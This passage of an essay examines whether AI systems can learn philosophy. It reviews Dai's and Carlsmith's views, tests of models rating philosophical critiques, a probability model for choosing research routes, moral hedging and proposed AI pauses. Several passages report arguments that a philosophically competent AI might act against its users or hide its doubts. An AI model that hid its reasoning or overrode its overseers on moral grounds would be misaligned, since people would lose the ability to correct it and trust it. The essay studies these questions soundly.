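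A rule could also succeed for reasons that do not apply to ethics. Physicists have done well by abandoning intuitions that conflict with simple theories, such as the intuition that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. But they could also test the simple theories and discard the many that were false. An AI that learned from this success to prefer simple theories to intuitions might accept a simple moral theory with terrible implications, and no experiment would correct it. Some philosophers would say the AI had found the truth, others would disagree, and its success in physics would not settle the dispute.

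Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges much of this. He allows that different domains may require different ways of reasoning, and that nobody may be able to reach the right moral view without starting with the right intuitions. He hopes that training for superintelligence would also produce more accurate intuitions, free of human failings such as neglecting the scale of a problem. He also suggests combining the views of several winners, so that the quirks of one constitution do less damage. If even this plan failed, he finds it hard to see how people could be sure that an AI had the right answers.

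### What training might leave out

Dai questions what an AI can learn from philosophers. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* he divided philosophical reasoning into three activities. Philosophers propose new ideas and arguments, they evaluate existing ones, and what they encounter changes a hidden state that affects how they do both in future. Parfit's late change of mind about the repugnant conclusion is an example of the third. Readers can see that he came to distrust his earlier way of reasoning, but they can't see everything in his decades of thinking that led him there.

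Dai thought training might teach an AI to evaluate arguments fairly well. He expected that teaching it to propose original ideas would be very hard, because philosophers have left too few examples for it to learn from. He thought the hidden changes would be just as hard to capture, since nobody can observe them. A developer might be tempted to train only an evaluator, then use a computer to search for the arguments it rates highest. Dai saw some chance that this would work out well, but without a deeper understanding of metaphilosophy, he couldn't be confident that it wouldn't end in disaster.

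An evaluator that is rarely wrong about any single argument can still approve mostly the wrong ones if excellent arguments are rare. Suppose the computer generates a million arguments, of which 100 are excellent, and the evaluator judges 99 per cent of arguments correctly. It will approve 99 of the excellent arguments and 9,999 of the others, so more than 99 per cent of its approvals will be mistakes. An evaluator that gives finer scores could do better by keeping only the highest-scoring arguments, but a thorough search will also find the arguments it overrates most.

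Dai wrote this in February 2019, and language models have since become better at proposing arguments than he expected. Models wrote about half of the 951 critiques in Cooper and colleagues' dataset. These were disproportionately weak, although the researchers had chosen some of them because they were hard to judge. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a partial view of how the reasoning develops. But this covers minutes of work on one problem and doesn't show how a philosopher gradually becomes suspicious of a whole style of argument.

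### Human-like philosophy and obedient AIs

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, thinks developers should aim for "human-like" philosophy. In an essay published by January 2026, he describes philosophy as, among other things, a way to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, which advanced AIs will often have to do. There may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices to, say, medical experiments on pigs, but people can still care that an AI does it the way they would on reflection. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to become capable of this by default and thinks the main challenge is making them disposed to do it. His leading example is manipulation, because an AI far cleverer than its users will have to recognise forms of it that they cannot understand. He does not think people must solve philosophy, or even find a reliable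 procedure for solving it, before they build such AIs, since many questions can wait and the worst kinds of AI misbehaviour are easy to classify. But he thinks ethics may be unusually hard to teach, because it never provides the empirical feedback that forecasters get by testing their methods on short-term predictions. He also acknowledges that his standard leaves open whose way of doing philosophy an AI should follow.

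Dai has argued that philosophical competence may conflict with alignment, meaning reliably serving human values or intentions. Since metaethics is unsettled, he thinks a competent reasoner should be uncertain about the nature of values, and on some plausible views serving humans could be wrong. If there are objective moral facts, for example, an AI should perhaps follow them when they conflict with what its users want. Training an AI never to doubt that it should serve humans could therefore distort its philosophy. It might become dogmatically anti-realist, refuse to question its own values, or learn to hide its doubts. One commenter suggested having one system do philosophical research without acting on it while others follow instructions. That could reduce the conflict, but people would still have to decide when the instruction-following systems should act on the research. An AI with moral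 doubts might also conclude that it should defer to humans until it knows more. Dai was unsure how much weight to give his argument.

### What tests of AI systems have found

Direct tests of philosophical reasoning in AI systems are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026, and some of the older ones measured how closely a system resembled a philosopher instead of how well it reasoned. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) reviews an early experiment in which researchers trained the language model GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asked people to tell its answers from his. Experts on Dennett did better than chance but worse than the researchers had expected. A model can pass this kind of test by copying a philosopher's style and favourite ways of arguing, without being able to judge whether an argument works.

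Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, studied how well AI does philosophy. They interviewed 16 philosophy scholars and students each year from 2023 to 2025, and had them rate answers without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. The participants thought the AI was good at formal logic and at reproducing existing knowledge, but weak at originality and at developing a position through objections and replies. They became more comfortable using it as a tool, but still doubted that it was capable of genuine philosophical thought. Because there were so few participants, the study is better evidence of what some philosophers think of AI than of how good its philosophy is.

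In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions had uncontroversial answers, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case, and others asked for the model's own view on questions decision theorists dispute. More capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory, which recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer may see this as a sign that models get wiser as they improve, but a two-boxer can reply that they have picked up a popular error. The uncontroversial questions are therefore the better measure of skill.

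*ArgBench* (2026) brings together 46 existing tests, most of them not about philosophy, of skills such as finding the arguments in a text, generating new ones and assessing their quality. Across five families of language models, assessing quality was the hardest skill, which is discouraging for plans that rely on AI graders, since graders need that skill most. Training a model on some of the tasks did not reliably improve its performance on others, though the results for quality assessment and reasoning were more promising.

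Cooper and colleagues ran the most informative test, which compared models' ratings of critiques with those of human experts. They collected short argumentative texts on ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, AI safety and politics, and critiques of those texts. The experts scored each critique on how central its target was, how successfully it attacked that target, whether its claims were true, and how clear it was, then gave it an overall score.

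One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore morally ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The hidden moral claim is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Claude Opus 4, a model released by Anthropic in 2025, gave the mistaken critique 0.9 and called it devastating. The researchers found it typical for a model to reach a wrong conclusion without much thought, and they could prevent some of these failures by showing the model worked examples.

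They compared models on pairs of critiques of the same text. A model got no penalty if it ranked a pair in the same order as the main expert rater. If it reversed the order, its penalty was the difference between the expert's two scores, so ranking a critique the expert scored 0.2 above one scored 0.9 gave a penalty of 0.7. Over 856 pairs, random ratings had an average penalty of 0.173. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, had 0.080, though the next few were within the margin of error. Newer and larger models generally did better, which gives some support to the idea that philosophical skill comes with general ability.

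The researchers also compared GPT-5 with people by measuring how far their scores were from Cooper's first scores. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated, the average difference was 0.139 for Oesterheld and 0.208 for GPT-5. Two other raters were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was. The researchers concluded that the best models were "beginning to get close to expert performance". This may be too generous, because they also warn that a model could do well by picking up on style. Long critiques they wrote themselves were almost always strong, while those written by models were often weak.

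Many of the models have a "thinking" mode, in which they produce extra reasoning before they answer. Developers improve this reasoning mainly with mathematics and programming problems, whose answers they can check. Comparing models with and without thinking mode is therefore a rough test of the assumption behind Shulman's plan. The table shows the average penalty for six models, and lower numbers are better.

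| Model | Without thinking mode | With thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |

Thinking helped in six of the ten pairs the researchers compared, hurt in three and made no difference in one. (Four of the ten are not in the table.) The differences were small compared with the margin of error of about 0.02 on each score. The researchers had expected longer reasoning to help. Their best guess is that training on problems with checkable answers does not carry over to conceptual questions.

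That would count against Shulman's plan, but other results from the same test suggest the opposite. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason at length, had a penalty of 0.094, while GPT-4.1, which lacks that training, had 0.127. The two models may differ in many other ways, so the gap doesn't show that the training caused the improvement. The models also wrote out some reasoning before giving a score even with thinking mode off, so comparing results with it on and off measures only the benefit of additional reasoning. And Shulman has in mind superintelligent AIs selected for good rules of reasoning, which could differ greatly from a 2025 model given more time to think.

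The test includes no models from after August 2025. Repeating it with the models of late 2026 would take fairly little work, because the experts have already done their ratings. If thinking mode now clearly helped, even when differences in style were removed from the critiques, developers would have some measured evidence that skill can carry over from problems with answers to problems without them.

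## Dividing effort between the two routes and their alternatives

People who fund or do this research have to choose a route before anyone knows how well AIs can learn philosophy from training. A small model can show how confident they would need to be in metaphilosophy to choose it. The model's numbers are invented, so it can't establish which route is better, but it shows which beliefs the choice depends on.

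### A model of the choice

Suppose an AI's builders need answers to all of *n* independent philosophical questions, and philosophers who work on them directly have a probability *p* of settling each one in time. The direct route then succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. The metaphilosophical route requires that researchers find a method (with probability *m*), that the method transfer to the builders' questions (*t*), and that people be able to trust its answers (*v*). If *t* and *v* are each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, this route succeeds with probability *m* × *t* × *v*.

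Suppose *p* is 0.3, and *t* and *v* are both 0.7. With three questions, the direct route succeeds with probability 0.3³, or 0.027, and the metaphilosophical route with probability 0.49*m*. The metaphilosophical route is therefore more likely to succeed if *m* is above 0.027/0.49, or about 0.055.

| Answers needed | Chance of success by the direct route | *m* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.61 |
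| 2 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 0.005 |

On these assumptions, the metaphilosophical route can be the better one even if metaphilosophy is no easier than the other questions. If metaphilosophy is exactly as hard as each of them, *m* is also 0.3 and the route succeeds with probability 0.147. That is higher than the direct route's probability of success when the builders need two or more answers, and lower when they need only one.

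The model's assumptions favor metaphilosophy, though. It assumes that a method transfers either to every question or to none, but a method might help a lot with population ethics and very little with moral realism. It also treats the questions as independent, but if human minds are bad at philosophy, philosophers will probably fail at all of them. And it assigns no value to settling two questions out of three. The next table changes one assumption at a time, with three questions throughout.

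| Assumption | Direct route | *m* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.027 | 0.055 |
| The method has a separate 0.7 chance of transferring to each question | 0.027 | 0.11 |
| Every question has a 0.55 chance if philosophy is tractable and 0.05 if it isn't, and both cases are equally likely | 0.083 | 0.17 |
| Researchers can find a method only after philosophers have settled one question directly | 0.027 | 0.18 |
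| Half the value comes from separate answers and half only from having all three | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| All the value comes from separate answers, or the questions stand or fall together | 0.3 | 0.61 |

In the row where method depends on an earlier success, philosophers work on one question and switch to metaphilosophy if they settle it. This plan's chance of success is 0.3 × 0.49 × *m*. If settling any of the three questions were enough, the chance of getting to metaphilosophy would rise from 0.3 to 0.66 and the threshold would fall to about 0.08, but philosophers would have to work on all three.

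A wrong answer that people trust could also be worse than no answer. Suppose builders act on every method that researchers find, and a bad method does as much harm as a good one does good. The expected value of the metaphilosophical route is then *m* × (0.49 − 0.51), which is negative however large *m* is. If builders caught half of the bad methods before using them, the expected value would be positive, and the threshold for three questions would be about 0.11. Philosophers on the direct route can make confident mistakes too, so a full comparison would also subtract the harm from those.

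### Which inputs matter, and which are guesses

With three questions, raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the threshold for *m* from 0.002 to 0.26. Raising both *t* and *v* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers it only from 0.11 to 0.03. So the result depends mostly on how hard the questions are, how many the builders need answered, and whether some answers are worth having without the others.

Builders could estimate *n* roughly by listing the decisions their AI will face and asking which depend on a disputed question. They could estimate *t* by trying a method on questions its inventors had not looked at. Judging by philosophy's record, a *p* of 0.3 within a few decades looks generous. But a low *p* strengthens the case for metaphilosophy less than the formula implies, because whatever makes philosophers slow at ethics may make them slow at metaphilosophy too.

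Nobody can estimate *m* or *v* with any confidence. A reasonable person could put *m* at 0.2 or at 0.002, and most of the thresholds for three questions fall between those values. Estimating *v* means saying how often people would be right to trust answers they can't check.

In this model, a field should concentrate its effort on one route if it needs all three answers, but can split it if a few would be useful. Suppose half the effort on a question is equivalent to one of two independent attempts that together give the full chance of success. Halving the effort then reduces *p* from 0.3 to 0.16, and the chance of settling all three questions falls from 0.027 to 0.004. At the break-even value of *m*, an even split between the routes succeeds with probability 0.018, which is worse than putting all the effort into either. If each answer has its own value, however, an even split at break-even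 is slightly better, because it settles a given question with probability 0.32 instead of 0.30. One person adds only a little to others' work, so for that person the argument from neglect may matter more than the best split for the whole field.

### Schemes that work whichever philosophy is right

Builders might avoid needing the answers. Dai's first alternative to devising your own metaethics is to design safety schemes that don't depend on controversial philosophical ideas. If a scheme might contain a hidden dependence on such ideas, its designers would explain, for every plausible position people hold, why the outcome would be at least acceptable if that position were true.

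Newcomb's problem shows how this could work. Causal and evidential decision theorists can agree to build an AI that takes one box if they know that the predictor will examine the finished AI before deciding whether to fill the box. They would still disagree if the predictor had made its forecast before they started work.

Metaethics is harder to design around. An AI that does what its users would want after careful reflection should satisfy most anti-realists. It would also satisfy a realist who thinks reflection leads people towards the moral facts, but not one who thinks people could reflect for ever and still be wrong. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that many plausible positions rule out full alignment to humans. If so, no fully aligned AI can be acceptable on every plausible position, and designers would have to settle for something like an AI that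 leaves people able to change course.

The designers would also have to check many combinations of positions. Two on Newcomb's problem, five on population ethics and four on metaethics make 40, and deciding which positions are plausible enough to include takes philosophical judgement. Still, they would only have to show that nothing terrible happens under each combination, which is much less work than finding out which one is true.

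Another way to stay neutral is to have the AI learn how people want to deliberate instead of what they should conclude. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that an AI which learns human values would have to do moral philosophy exactly as a human would, and do it well, although nobody can define what that means. In the comments, Paul Christiano said he had the impression that the computer scientist Stuart Russell would reply that people have preferences about how to deliberate on moral questions, and that the AI should learn those preferences and then carry out the deliberation. Vladimir Nesov added that builders could leave the philosophy until after building the AI, provided its values were general enough to represent unexpected later progress.

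Dai worried that many of the people at the centre of such a scheme don't know what their values are or how to find out, and that many others think they know but are wrong.

### Hedging across moral theories

A builder who can't rule out several moral theories could give each a probability and choose an option that does reasonably well on all of them. Suppose the builder thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that average welfare is what matters and a 40 per cent chance that total welfare is, and must choose among three futures.

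| Future | People and their welfare | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10,000 people at 10 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Middle | 100,000 people at 8 | 8 | 800,000 |
| Vast | 1,000,000 people at 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Adding up the raw numbers would be a mistake, because totals are so much larger than averages that the vast future would win even if the builder gave the total theory only a 1 in 20,000 chance of being right. The builder needs a common scale for the two theories, such as one that scores each theory's best option as 1 and its worst as 0. The small future, which a builder following only the more likely theory would choose, then scores 0.6 overall, and the vast one scores 0.4. The middle future scores 0.78 because it comes close to the best on both theories.

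But the scale depends on which options are available. If someone adds a future with 100 million people at 0.5, the middle future no longer scores well on totals, and its overall score falls to 0.48. The small future now wins with 0.6. It is strange that adding an option the builder doesn't take changes the choice.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggest imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. This avoids comparing the theories' units of value directly, but the result depends on the bargaining rules, and people who disagree about ethics may well disagree about those too.

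Hedging is simpler in Newcomb's problem, where the payoffs under both theories are in dollars. At 99 per cent accuracy, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more under evidential decision theory, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under causal decision theory. Someone who treats a dollar as equally important on each theory should take one box if they give the evidential theory more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being right. Nozick later proposed weighing the two theories in roughly this way. A convinced two-boxer can still give the evidential theory no weight.

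A hedging AI would need probabilities for the theories, and it can't hedge against a theory nobody has thought of. It might also act against its users if it came to think morality required this. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai favoured research into making morally uncertain AIs safer for people, so that developers would face less of a trade-off between safety and building an AI that tries to do what is actually good.

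### Buying time

Slowing AI down would give both routes more time. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai reasoned that if philosophical debate is like a General Turing Machine that people can't copy, they should put layers of protection around it, which suggests coordinating globally to stop technological progress until the debate has gone further. Dai has since written that reducing every serious AI risk to an acceptable level probably requires a long pause, perhaps of several decades. 80,000 Hours' *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* suggests more modestly that people who suspect they misunderstand the world can at least put future generations, who may be wiser and have more time, in a better position to work things out.

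AI companies became much more open to delay during 2026. In August, Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that they had no formal agreement to slow down, although the White House planned to vet the most advanced models before their wide release and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry body to test them. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span on 12 September.

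On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic was using the time to strengthen safeguards and bring the model closer to human values, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to compliance, safety and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees, while smaller research projects continued.

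Amodei also proposed a federal law. According to UA.News, it would let a regulator ban dangerous models, and would bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards. At first, companies would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. OpenAI's leaders responded a few hours later by proposing a limit on how far an AI's intelligence may exceed that of humans, which would rise as safety methods improve. They didn't say what the government's role would be or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

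These plans still faced obstacles. President Trump was sceptical of the September calls to slow down, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed that the industry needed to. Competitors who agree to slow down together might also be breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether they would be.

The delays are very short compared with the 30 years Dai wants. Six weeks is about 0.4 per cent of that time, and it would take about 120 consecutive 90-day waits to fill it. A limit that rose only as safety methods improved could last much longer. But OpenAI's first test for raising it would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing, and an AI could pass that test while being bad at philosophy.

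Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, tentatively prefers an international pause in two years to one now, though he supports efforts to bring a pause closer. He thinks a pause could plausibly be ten times as useful once AIs can help with the problems, and he expects AI to speed up philosophy more than experimental science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. Dai once made the same point about experiments, but he fears that AIs will be worse at philosophy than at other subjects, and might even slow it down by persuading people of bad ideas. He also asked why there should be only one pause, since an early one could set a precedent and give people time to make later AIs better at philosophy.

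Davidson's figure is not enough to rule out an early pause. If a pause now is worth 1 and a later one is worth 10, pausing now is worthwhile unless it reduces the chance of the later pause by more than 10 percentage points. The disagreement is therefore largely about politics, and about whether one pause makes another more likely or uses up people's willingness to pause. Dai accepts that if people are willing to have only one short pause, it is unclear when to use it.

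How long to wait is also partly an ethical question, so even buying time is not neutral between moral theories. Two decades ago Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian could justify delaying technology by more than 10 million years if doing so reduced existential risk by one percentage point. His calculation counts the enormous number of people who might live later. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would give much more weight to the cures those people might miss.

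### Who should work on it now

Dai called metaphilosophy a "small-chance-of-high-return" project, and he also wanted someone to try it because failure would be some evidence that the problem is hard. Without such evidence, he didn't know how to convince people to accept drastic measures such as stopping technological progress. He didn't expect a failed attempt to be very persuasive, and he is probably right, since sceptics could blame the people who had failed. He also thought metaphilosophy was less likely to do harm than anything else he could work on in AI, which is a reason to work on it that doesn't depend on *m*.

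Christiano took a different view in the discussion below Armstrong's post. In 2016 he tentatively guessed that philosophical errors would do only modest harm in total "over the next subjective century". He presumably meant the time it takes people and AIs to do a century's worth of thinking. If AIs thought 50 times as fast as people, that century could pass in two years. He allowed for exceptions, such as deciding how to bargain or how much risk of extinction to accept for the sake of speed. But he rejected the idea that people must answer a wide range of philosophical questions before building AI, and thought they should treat metaphilosophy and the control of AI as separate problems. If he was right, *n* is small for the first advanced AIs, which favours the direct route.

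Five years later, Christiano sounded more worried about the longer run. In an interview with Filan (2021), he estimated the expected loss from failing to align AI at 10 or 20 per cent of humanity's potential. Among the other risks from AI, he was most scared that it would change how people work out what they want. He said people don't get many tries at this, because a society that has taken a bad path will be happy with where it ended up, and nobody outside it can tell it to start again. This is consistent with his earlier guess, since a mistaken answer may do little harm during the first subjective century, while a damaged process for finding answers could affect everything that comes after.

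Connor Leahy would put urgent practical work first. He told Dai in 2023 that people would probably die without very rapid progress on regulation and AI safety, and that any good future in which metaphilosophy is solved depends on humanity not going extinct in the next five years. He thought people could make real progress on metaphilosophy if they had a few more years or decades, so he saw slowing AI down as the way to help philosophy too. Dai answered that extinction isn't the worst possible outcome, and that building an obedient AI without ensuring the resulting civilisation is safe might not be good. Leahy considered the very bad futures Dai had in mind extremely unlikely, and thought ordinary human decency would prevent most of them. Both want more time, so their disagreement matters most for the few people who could do either kind of work.

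Someone considering starting a grant programme in this area asked Dai how he would spend $1 billion on AI labour at the critical moment if there were no pause. Dai said it would depend on what the AIs were good at. He had recently concluded that people are terrible at high-level strategy as well as philosophy, so an AI's competence at strategy might matter more. He would first ask a strategically competent AI what questions he should be asking it.

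In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that most people should work on problems that look tractable, but that at least one person should work full-time on metaphilosophy, because the methods everyone uses to judge the existing plans may be badly wrong. Another participant agreed but wanted a much narrower project than solving every problem or finding a perfect standard of truth. They feared that people would attempt the impossible and then use their failure to justify policies with very large downsides, such as a pause. Dai had a similar use in mind for a failed attempt. The second participant also thought that philosophy and politics together could probably secure 80 or 90 per cent of the future's value, and far more easily than all of it. Someone who believes this gives a lot of partial credit, which in the model greatly weakens the case for metaphilosophy.

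The defender of the portfolio replied that narrowing the project too soon would lead researchers back to the strategies they wanted an alternative to. That is a risk if the narrowing is permanent, but a researcher could start with one disputed rule, such as one for weighing intuitions about cases against general principles, and widen the project if the work helped with a question it wasn't designed for. That result would also give funders their first real evidence about *t*.
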